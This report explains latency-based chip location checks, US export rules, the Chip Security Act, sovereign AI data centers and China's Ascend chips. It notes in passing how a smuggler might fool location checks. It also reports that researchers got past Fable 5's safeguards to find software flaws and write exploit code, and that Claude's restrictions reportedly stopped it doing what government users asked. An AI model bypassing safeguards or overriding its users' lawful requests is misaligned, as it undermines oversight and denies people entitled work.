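A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). Suppose a computer at Nvidia sends a message to a customer's server and gets a reply after *t* milliseconds. The signal had to make the trip twice, so the server's distance *d* can't be more than

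*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 km

A 10 ms round trip therefore means the server is within 1,000 km of Nvidia's computer. The table shows what Nvidia could prove from different delays if that computer were in Singapore.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | What lies within it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, the southern tip of Malaysia, some Indonesian islands |
| 4 ms | 400 km | Also Kuala Lumpur |
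| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Also Jakarta |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Also Hong Kong and Shenzhen |

A reply within 10 ms rules out mainland China and the Chinese island of Hainan, whose southern tip is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply after 30 ms proves much less, because the server could be in Shenzhen or in Singapore on a slow connection. Cable detours and delays in network equipment can make a server look farther away than it is, but no server can look much nearer. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would raise the maximum distance for a 10 ms reply to only 1,500 km.

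Measuring from several places narrows the area, because the server has to be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, or about a third of a millisecond of reply time. That is easily enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. It is less useful in Hanoi, which is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to arrive within 1.4 ms to show that a server was still in Vietnam.

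The check also has to confirm that the right machine is answering. If ordinary software on the server can reply, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for chips in China. If the chip itself has to sign each reply, the computer in Singapore must forward the message to China and wait, and the extra delay reveals that the chips are elsewhere. But signing takes time, which weakens the test because each additional 5 ms adds 500 km to the chip's possible distance. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that well-resourced adversaries could still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

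A smuggler's easier option is not to install the agent. Fleet Intelligence can't find a chip that never reports, but it can show that chips are missing. If Nvidia sold 10,000 chips to a neocloud in Malaysia and only 7,000 report, Nvidia or a US official can ask to see the other 3,000. This is probably the tool's main value against smuggling, but it works only if customers have to enroll every chip they buy.

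### Does Nvidia have a kill switch?

The Fleet Intelligence agent can only read data, so it can't disable a chip. Anyone can inspect the agent's code to confirm this, and the customer can delete the agent from the server. Nvidia describes no mechanism that stops a chip when it fails attestation.

But the public code covers only the agent. The firmware inside the chip is closed and only Nvidia can sign it, so an outsider can't rule out a hidden function by reading the public code. China's regulator made its allegations about the H20 without publicly demonstrating a working backdoor. Nvidia's denial is therefore plausible but hard to verify, and it doesn't cover what a future firmware update could contain. A disconnected site has some protection either way, because no one can send its chips a command over the internet.

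Nvidia also argues against kill switches because its chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic systems, and anyone who stole the means to disable them could do enormous damage. It compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that combined strong encryption with a backdoor for the authorities. Security researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system.

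The argument is strong against a control that can shut chips down, but much weaker against a program that only reports their location. And Nvidia already keeps one secret that all its recent chips depend on, the signing key for their firmware. Someone who stole that key could make malicious firmware that the chips would accept, but would still need a way to install it.

In its 2025 denial, Nvidia also distinguished hardware backdoors from acceptable "optional software features, controlled by the user," such as a phone's remote-wipe function. Fleet Intelligence was one of these optional features when Nvidia introduced it. It is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States, although they still install it themselves and can see what it sends.

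These events partly support Beijing's suspicion. Nvidia was demonstrating location software within five months of the summons, and lawmakers in Washington had openly asked for it, so a Chinese official could reasonably expect American chips to become easier to track. There is still no public evidence that Nvidia could shut down an H20 remotely, which was the more serious accusation.

### What happens to a neocloud that refuses

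Nvidia's announcement doesn't state a penalty. It also doesn't give a start date or say which chip generations the requirement covers, as Voltgrid News notes.

The rule for Southeast Asia comes closest to a stated consequence, since a company there that doesn't register can't become an official partner. Another report suggests Nvidia could also withhold the chips themselves. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account from The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia now wants to know who a neocloud's customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. According to the same account, Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published these requirements.

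Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia can serve cooperative customers first and hardly needs a formal penalty for the others. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new compliance work would slow down honest customers, but said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it."

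A neocloud that refuses could also lose its updates, though less directly. A company whose chips don't report is more likely to be audited. If the audit shows that it passed chips on to a banned buyer, General Prohibition Ten forbids Nvidia from knowingly servicing those chips. Nvidia could also tie updates to the tool, for example by offering new firmware only to sites whose chips report, but it has not announced any such plan.

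### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Location checks can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them, and a delay measurement would correctly place them there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026.

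Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data center if it knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure US export rules use for chips. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

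The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. For example, a Malaysian neocloud that lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold, at about 7.9 million points. Renting the same company 400 more would raise the total to about 14.2 million, and the neocloud would need a US license even though no chip had moved. It would still need one if the extra 400 were in Thailand but the two sites worked as one linked system. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

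Data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Like Nvidia's requirement, this threatens future purchases more than the machines already running. But Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers related software, so an operator above the limit might need a license for some updates.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if suppliers report the deliveries. The bureau also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop server shipments to the four Southeast Asian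 countries (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*).

Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide, which helps explain why it reportedly wants customer lists as well as locations. Fleet Intelligence shows where a neocloud's chips are and how busy they are, but only the neocloud's own records show who pays to use them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

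Nvidia can drop or relax its own requirement at any time, while the Chip Security Act would put location checks into law. The bill's supporters can point to a real smuggling problem. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling. Two senators then asked whether Huang's earlier remarks about smuggling had misled the officials who approved chip sales to China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

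*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to help verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, and the department would decide which to require. A chip already in a foreign data center would apparently not need one if it stayed with its owner.

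The passages that Rehman quotes require reports to the government if a mechanism still "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. None of them requires the chip to stop working. Chips at an air-gapped site can't answer a location request, so the operator would probably have to accept inspections.

The bill would also have the department study stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, then allow it another two years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. The original bill from May 2025 had shorter deadlines. Rehman, who favors the bill, also objects that periodic inspections are too predictable, because an operator who knows the date can move evidence off-site beforehand.

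The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing. Foster made the claim in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes. Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it.

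Foster has an interest in the bill, and the association speaks for companies that would bear its costs. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe, because it shows that Nvidia can locate chips when the customer cooperates. The association's doubts are more reasonable when the customer doesn't cooperate, because no one has publicly shown that a location check can withstand a smuggler with money, engineers and physical possession of the chip.

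The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text came out on December 8. It contains the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, and would go to both chambers for a final vote after the House Rules Committee, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days with bipartisan support, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As of December 9 neither chamber had held the final vote, and the negotiators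 may have changed the details of the March version.

### Chips that limit themselves

Some proposals would use the chip or its software to enforce rules as well as monitor customers. The US government briefly considered one in early 2026. On March 5, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft export rule under which even buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. A small buyer could avoid the license requirement if the vendor monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to run software that prevented the chips from being linked into a larger cluster.

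Training the most advanced AI models takes many thousands of chips working together. Such a limit would still let a university with 500 chips run models and do research, but it would stop a smuggler from combining chips from 20 such buyers into one cluster of 10,000. The draft set other conditions for larger purchases. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and for 200,000 or more, the country might have to invest in American data centers or offer security guarantees.

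Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, told Reuters that the rule could help fight smuggling. But he thought its license requirements were too broad and suspected that the administration wanted to use them as leverage over allies. On March 13, eight days after the Reuters report, the government withdrew the draft. An official called all discussion of it preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

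Researchers have proposed going further, with chips that work only while they hold a valid license. The vendor or a government would sign a small license file, and the chip would check the signature much as it checks its firmware. The license would cover a set period or amount of computation. When it ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner loaded a new one. In some designs the owner can carry the file to the chip by hand, so the site needs no internet connection and no one has to track the chip continuously.

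A chip that stops working when its license expires would be worth much less to a smuggler. With a 90-day license, it would be useless within three months of disappearing, even if no one ever found it. A government might then allow sales to countries it now considers too risky, and it could use the same licenses to enforce an international agreement on large AI systems.

Lawful owners would newly depend on license renewals. Today, plain servers that are cut off decline slowly over years. With 90-day licenses, the whole data center would stop within three months, as Nvidia's vGPUs do when their leases expire. A three-year license would be much safer for the customer, but a smuggler could then use the chip for much of its working life. No license period avoids this conflict, because a license expires the same way on a stolen chip as on one owned by a ministry that has fallen out with Washington.

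Nvidia's security argument is strongest against licensing. A stolen licensing key could let smugglers issue their own licenses, and a failure in the licensing system could stop chips in compliant hospitals and banks. Foreign buyers would also have good reason to prefer Chinese chips. Chips already in use lack the necessary hardware or firmware, so licensed chips would take years to make up most of the world's supply.

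Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

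## National AI data centers built on foreign chips

A country that hosts and runs an AI data center controls the building, the staff and the customers' data. If the chips come from Nvidia, the country still depends on an American company for firmware, CUDA and the next generation of hardware. This is true of large projects in Munich, near Paris and in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), although the UAE has had to accept much more American control than Germany or France.

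### Munich and Paris

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecom company, runs the Industrial AI Cloud in a renovated data center in Munich. The company calls it a "purely private-sector initiative," though the German state owns a large minority of Telekom's shares. Deutsche Telekom says the cloud runs on nearly 10,000 chips, all from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Some are in DGX B200 systems, Nvidia's own AI servers, and others are in RTX PRO servers, which can also handle 3D graphics. RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom launches industrial AI factory in Munich* names Polarise as the data center partner and reports that customers were using more than a third of the capacity at launch.

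Deutsche Telekom and the German software company SAP provide the platform on which customers build their applications. A German manufacturer using the site therefore deals with German companies for almost everything it can see, but the layer underneath is Nvidia's. Telekom lists Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries, its 3D simulation platform Omniverse, and AI Enterprise, its paid bundle of software and support, as running there. The DGX systems can run AI on bare metal without a license server. The RTX PRO servers are more exposed to Nvidia's licensing, because Telekom would need vGPU licenses to divide them among virtual workstations.

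The French project belongs to Mistral, France's leading AI model developer, and is in Bruyères-le-Châtel, 40 km south of Paris. In 2025 the cloud company Fluidstack and the French data center builder Eclairion agreed to build a cluster there for Mistral, according to AIwire's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deploy High-Density AI Supercomputer in France* (2025). Nvidia counts 18,000 GB200 systems in Mistral's first deployment, which is already running. A group of 13,800 newer GB300 chips appears to be separate. Seven banks, advised by the law firm Linklaters, lent $830 million to install, operate and maintain those chips, or about $60,000 per chip. Five of the banks are French, including the state investment bank Bpifrance.

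Mistral trains its own models on these machines and also serves outside customers, so Nvidia may count it as a neocloud and require Fleet Intelligence there. Of the three projects, this one has the most local control above the hardware, because Mistral both develops the models and runs the servers. But like Telekom, Mistral can't sign GSP firmware.

Neither European project normally needs a US license to buy chips, since the main American chip controls don't cover Germany or France. But the November 2026 rule on remote access applies to both projects. If Telekom rented a Chinese company the equivalent of 760 H100s, its suppliers would need a license to send it more advanced chips.

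### The UAE

The Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a plan that reportedly lets the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would get most of the rest, which would number about 400,000 in a year when the UAE used its full quota. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promising that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the country's advanced chips.

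The Trump administration dropped its predecessor's planned worldwide limits on chip sales just before the visit, but older rules still required government approval for every sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Just Security. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). For G42, that was about a third of one year's share under the plan. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," and the department said it would monitor their compliance (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit, the Emirati ambassador told Middle East AI News (*US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*).

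G42 is also building a data center called Stargate UAE. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* describes it as a 1-gigawatt project. Under the plan the partners announced in 2025, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its rules by removing the UAE from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions and adding it to group A:5, which includes most of America's close allies and can use more license exceptions. Exporters still have to confirm that the US government has put the buyer and every end user on an approved list for the exception they want to use, according to the law firm Skadden's guide, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the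 UAE* (2026). The US government has therefore moved from approving individual sales to approving companies, and a company removed from the list would need licenses again.

The table shows who controls each layer. "Local" means a company based in the country.

| Layer | Munich | Near Paris | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Local | Local | Local |
| Ownership of the chips | Local | Local, with bank loans | Local for G42's fifth, mostly American for the rest |
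| Daily operation | Local | Local | Mostly American |
| AI models | Customer's choice | Local (Mistral) or customer's choice | Customer's choice |
| Open kernel modules | Local engineers can change them | Same | Same, for the owner of the chips |
| CUDA and the rest of the driver | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Supply of new chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia, with US approval of each buyer |

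### Why the dependence continues

The signing key is the simplest reason these data centers still depend on Nvidia. Telekom and Mistral would have to wait for Nvidia to fix a flaw in the GSP firmware, however good their own driver engineers were, because only Nvidia can sign the corrected version.

The software that customers bring ties the sites to Nvidia more gradually. Telekom built its cloud for manufacturers, and its first users include PhysicsX, which makes engineering simulations, and the robotics company Agile Robots. Anything they write with Omniverse or the CUDA-X libraries will need rewriting before it runs on another vendor's chips. Each new customer makes it harder for Telekom to switch vendors, even though it has signed nothing that forbids switching.

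Switching vendors would often just replace one American company with another. According to Voronoi, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon shipped about 97% of the computing power in new AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. AMD's open software would leave a German site's operators less helpless after a cut-off, but AMD must obey the same US export orders as Nvidia. Huawei shipped about 3%, and the US government has warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips may break American law. No European company sells a comparable chip in large numbers.

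Buyers also renew their dependence whenever they expand. Mistral began with the GB200, moved to the GB300 and wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027, compared with 44 megawatts at the new site near Paris. It will have to buy several times as many chips as it has now, and code written for CUDA gives it a good reason to stay with Nvidia. Its lenders may also prefer Nvidia. The $830 million loan is limited recourse, so if it isn't repaid, the banks can mainly claim the project's own income and assets. They presumably want chips that are easy to rent out or resell.

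The last reason is that buyers and politicians judge these projects mostly by size and speed. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from publicity, not contracts. Telekom's announcement, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe* (Schindera), gives the number of chips, a 50% increase in Germany's AI computing power and a timeline of six months from idea to launch. Telekom later added that all 450 million EU citizens could use an AI assistant on the site at once, or about 45,000 people per chip. Nobody had to publish how long the site could run without Nvidia. Six months is also too short to port much software to a second vendor's chips, so a buyer who wants capacity that quickly has more or less chosen Nvidia already.

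### The European Commission's sovereignty levels

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is an attempt to make control measurable for public buyers. It rates cloud services on five Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEALs), from 0 to 4. The European Commission (2026) calls level 2 "data sovereignty", level 3 "technological autonomy" and level 4 "full sovereignty". It also calculates an overall score from 48 criteria in eight categories.

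One category, supply chain, covers where the hardware and its firmware come from, how far the service relies on suppliers outside the EU, and how much of the chain the provider can inspect. According to heise online, the framework also considers technological independence for key components and protection from foreign authorities. The Commission's criteria are the right ones, and they include firmware, which most discussions of "sovereign cloud" leave out.

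According to arc42's *EU CSF*, the public body that buys the service sets the minimum level. In the Commission's own tender, bidders had to reach the minimum in all eight categories, so a good result in one couldn't make up for failure in another (European Cloud, 2026). The overall score does allow strong categories to offset weak ones. The unofficial *Cloud Sovereignty Score Calculator* gives supply chain the highest weight, 20%, so a service that got full marks everywhere else and nothing for its supply chain would still score 80%.

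The table applies the calculator's method to an imaginary AI data center like the one in Munich that has a European owner and operator and uses only Nvidia chips. The levels are assumptions, and a real assessor would work through all 48 criteria.

| Category | Weight | Assumed level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Data and AI | 10 | 4 | 10 |
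| Operational | 15 | 3 | 11.25 |
| Supply chain | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Technology | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Security and compliance | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Environment | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | | 68.75 |

A buyer who required level 2 in every category would have to reject this data center because of its supply chain. If a slightly more generous assessor gave the supply chain a 2, the center would qualify, although its score would rise by only five points, to 73.75. The result depends heavily on how an assessor treats a component that a European company owns outright but only an American company can update.

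Ordinary cloud providers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Safespring, a Swedish provider, gave itself 86.25% and, according to European Cloud, attributed its supply-chain limits to the prevalence of non-EU hardware. Almost every cloud server has an American-designed processor, so it can hardly be literally true that a level 3 provider has shown "supply chain independence from non-EU third parties," as webhosting.today (2026) puts it. Level 3 must allow some foreign hardware, and the question for AI data centers is whether it also allows a chip that can run only the foreign vendor's firmware.

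The Commission used the framework to award cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. One of the four winners is a joint venture with Google. The contracts average at most €30 million a year, which is small next to Mistral's loan for 13,800 chips, so they give Nvidia little reason to change anything.

Binding rules may come from the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission has been preparing to expand Europe's data centers and set common requirements for public buyers. The Executive Brief's *EU launches sovereignty package with auditable UAL cloud rules* describes new cloud levels, called UALs, that are probably part of the act. They would take account of control, jurisdiction, data processing, supply chain and security. The research firm Gartner warns that another set of levels could confuse buyers, who already have the SEALs and a separate German scheme, neither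 of which is binding. The European Parliament and the member governments usually take more than a year to agree on such a law. Until they do, a European ministry can buy an AI data center labeled sovereign without checking who controls the firmware.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Many organizations don't own AI chips. They send questions over the internet to a model that its developer runs in its own or rented data centers. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can take such a service away from foreigners, including those in allied countries.

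The American company Anthropic released two models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners working on cyberdefense. Three days later, according to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

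Anthropic chose to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because the US order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the government didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
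|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | US government | Applied export controls to both models |
| June 12 | Anthropic | Suspended both models for all users |
| June 26 | US government | Approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| June 30 | US government | Lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic | Restored access |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says much weaker models could do the same, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable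 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, whatever they used it for, because of a dispute about its safeguards in which they had no say. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, but on June 30 Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners' access with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that a company could break such an order indirectly if an internal tool gave its foreign employees access to a restricted model.

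A factory in Bavaria that had built a planning tool on Fable 5 would have lost the tool that Friday night. If the factory had run an openly available model on Telekom's chips in Munich, the tool would have kept working. Anthropic's computers have to produce every answer, so Anthropic can stop the service by no longer producing them. Nvidia takes no part in the calculations on Telekom's chips. If Nvidia were ordered to stop helping German customers, Telekom would lose updates, support and new chips, but the factory's tool would still work the next day.

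Owning chips therefore protects a country well from the fastest kind of cut-off, if it also has a copy of the model. A national data center whose users mainly call an American model over the internet lacks this protection. The factory could still have moved its tool to one of Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover, as could other users of hosted services whose tools didn't need the newest one.

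### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US military has also complained about depending on a vendor. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude models under a contract that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to relax these terms, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk. It canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

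Anthropic challenged the label in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April 2026 the court told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. A foreign government has to ask the same question about Nvidia's firmware.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in September by two votes to one, treating Anthropic's influence over Claude as a legitimate security concern. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the opinion as saying that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk that the law covers.

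The ruling has clear limits as a precedent for chips. It applies an American law on government purchasing, and the majority left the balancing of risks to the president and the secretary of war. Claude can refuse a task because of its purpose, but an H100 has no known way to distinguish a weapons simulation from a weather forecast. Anthropic had won a parallel case in California in August, over a separate designation under a different law. On October 13, it asked the full appeals court for a new hearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

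CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of American technology companies that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling counts more kinds of conduct as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with more uncertainty. The objection is reasonable, since almost every software company can restrict its product in the next update. But foreign governments that worry about a vendor's continuing influence can now cite an American court. If that influence is a risk to the Pentagon, which can use American law and courts against the vendor, it is presumably a greater risk to a ministry in Berlin or Abu Dhabi.

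Anthropic pointed out that the department contradicted itself by banning other contractors from using Claude while wanting Anthropic to keep supplying it to the department for up to six months. This may reflect the department's motives, but it also shows how hard it is to leave a supplier quickly, even with the Pentagon's money.

### The case that governments worry too much

An allied country arguably has little to fear from a cut-off of its existing chips. A vendor's business depends on customers believing that its products will keep working. If Nvidia stopped patching chips in Germany, buyers in Japan, Brazil and the Gulf would look for another supplier, and their governments would pay to develop one. The United States would lose the influence it has because other countries build on its technology. No such cut-off is known to have happened to AI chips in an allied country. An American government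 that wanted to pressure an ally could do so more effectively by blocking sales of the next generation of chips, which requires no cooperation from firmware engineers and works just as well against an air-gapped site.

The commercial part of this argument is right about Nvidia's interests. Nvidia could bear the loss of the Russian market, but it had strong reasons to keep selling in China. China's experience also supports the warning about lost markets, since domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market after years of American restrictions.

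But Nvidia doesn't make the decision alone, as the ban on the H20 showed. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 is even harder to reconcile with the argument, because it covered all foreign nationals, including those of allied countries, and cut off an American company's newest products three days after their release. The government reversed itself within three weeks, which optimists can take as proof that such measures don't last, but on June 12 nobody could have promised customers a reversal.

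American vendors would also lose sales slowly after cutting off Germany or France. China had Huawei and other chip companies that could grow when Nvidia's sales fell. Germany and France have none on that scale, so they would probably keep buying from American vendors for years, however angry they were. The threat of losing the German market would therefore be fairly weak for Nvidia in 2027, though it would be real in 2035.

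No allied country is known to have lost updates for its AI chips, but the record is short. Telekom's and Mistral's Blackwell clusters are about a year old at most, and the US government has treated AI chips as a major strategic good only since 2022. Two events came fairly close, though neither affected chips that customers already had. Allied users lost access to Fable 5 in June, and the reported halt to server shipments in November included Thailand, a formal American ally since the 1950s. A cut-off of patches in an allied country therefore looks unlikely, but not so unlikely that a defense ministry should ignore it.

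The third point, that refusing to sell new chips puts more pressure on a buyer than withholding patches, is the best supported. Suppose a national data center opens in 2027 with 10,000 chips and plans to replace them in 2031 with 10,000 that are each four times as powerful. If the vendor stops sending patches in 2028 but still sells new chips, a closed site can run at full capacity until 2031 and then replace everything as planned. If the vendor sends every patch but refuses to sell new chips, the center will have a quarter of its planned computing power in 2031, and less each year as the old chips fail. The UAE's experience fits this. The United States withheld new chips for a year while the terms were being settled. The UAE accepted reporting duties and American ownership of most of the chips, and there is no sign that firmware had to be raised in the talks.

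For shared public clouds and sites that depend on vGPU licenses, losing software support is a greater threat than being refused new chips, which would take a year or more to hurt them. A government that wanted to do real damage could cut off both. Operators normally replace aging, unpatched machines, so losing patches is much more dangerous when new chips are also unavailable.

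## Domestic chips: what China's Ascend program removes and what it leaves

China has gone further than any other country in replacing Nvidia, mainly with Huawei's Ascend chips. A Chinese data center that runs on Ascend needs no American driver, firmware signature, license or patch, so the US government has no software to withhold from machines already installed. But Chinese factories make the chips with Dutch, Japanese and American equipment, and most Chinese chip designers use American design software, so the United States can still affect how many chips China makes next year and how good they are.

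### What a domestic vendor changes

If researchers found a serious firmware flaw in both Nvidia's H200 and an Ascend chip, a Chinese cloud company could fix its H200s only if Nvidia was willing to send a patch and the US government allowed it. Huawei could write, sign and send a patch for the Ascend chips even if the US government objected.

The cloud company still depends on its vendor because it can't sign Ascend firmware, just as Deutsche Telekom can't sign Nvidia's. Huawei could raise its prices, end support early or put other customers first. But a Chinese court can enforce the contract, and the Chinese government can order Huawei to keep supplying a customer. Beijing could also order Huawei to cut a customer off, which gives it a power that Washington used to have.

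### Chips and output in 2026

Huawei sells its chips mostly in supernodes, groups of chips connected so closely that a program can use them almost as one computer. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) cites Huawei's figure of more than 1,000 deployed Ascend 910C supernodes. If all of them were the full-size version with 384 chips each, they would contain about 384,000 chips.

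The next generation, the Ascend 950, has been available on Huawei's cloud in China since the end of September 2026. According to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), the training version of the Ascend 960 is now due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, and a second version is due in the third quarter.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in the autumn that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026). This company claim is plausible, since domestic chips together passed half of the Chinese market by July. Huawei's main problem is production. Peddie notes "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up" in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

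Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a supernode with 384 Ascend 910Cs had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used about four times the electricity. Each Ascend chip therefore had about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, and each calculation took more than twice the energy. China has plenty of electricity, so it can accept the extra energy use more easily than most countries could.

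### CANN and the cost of leaving CUDA

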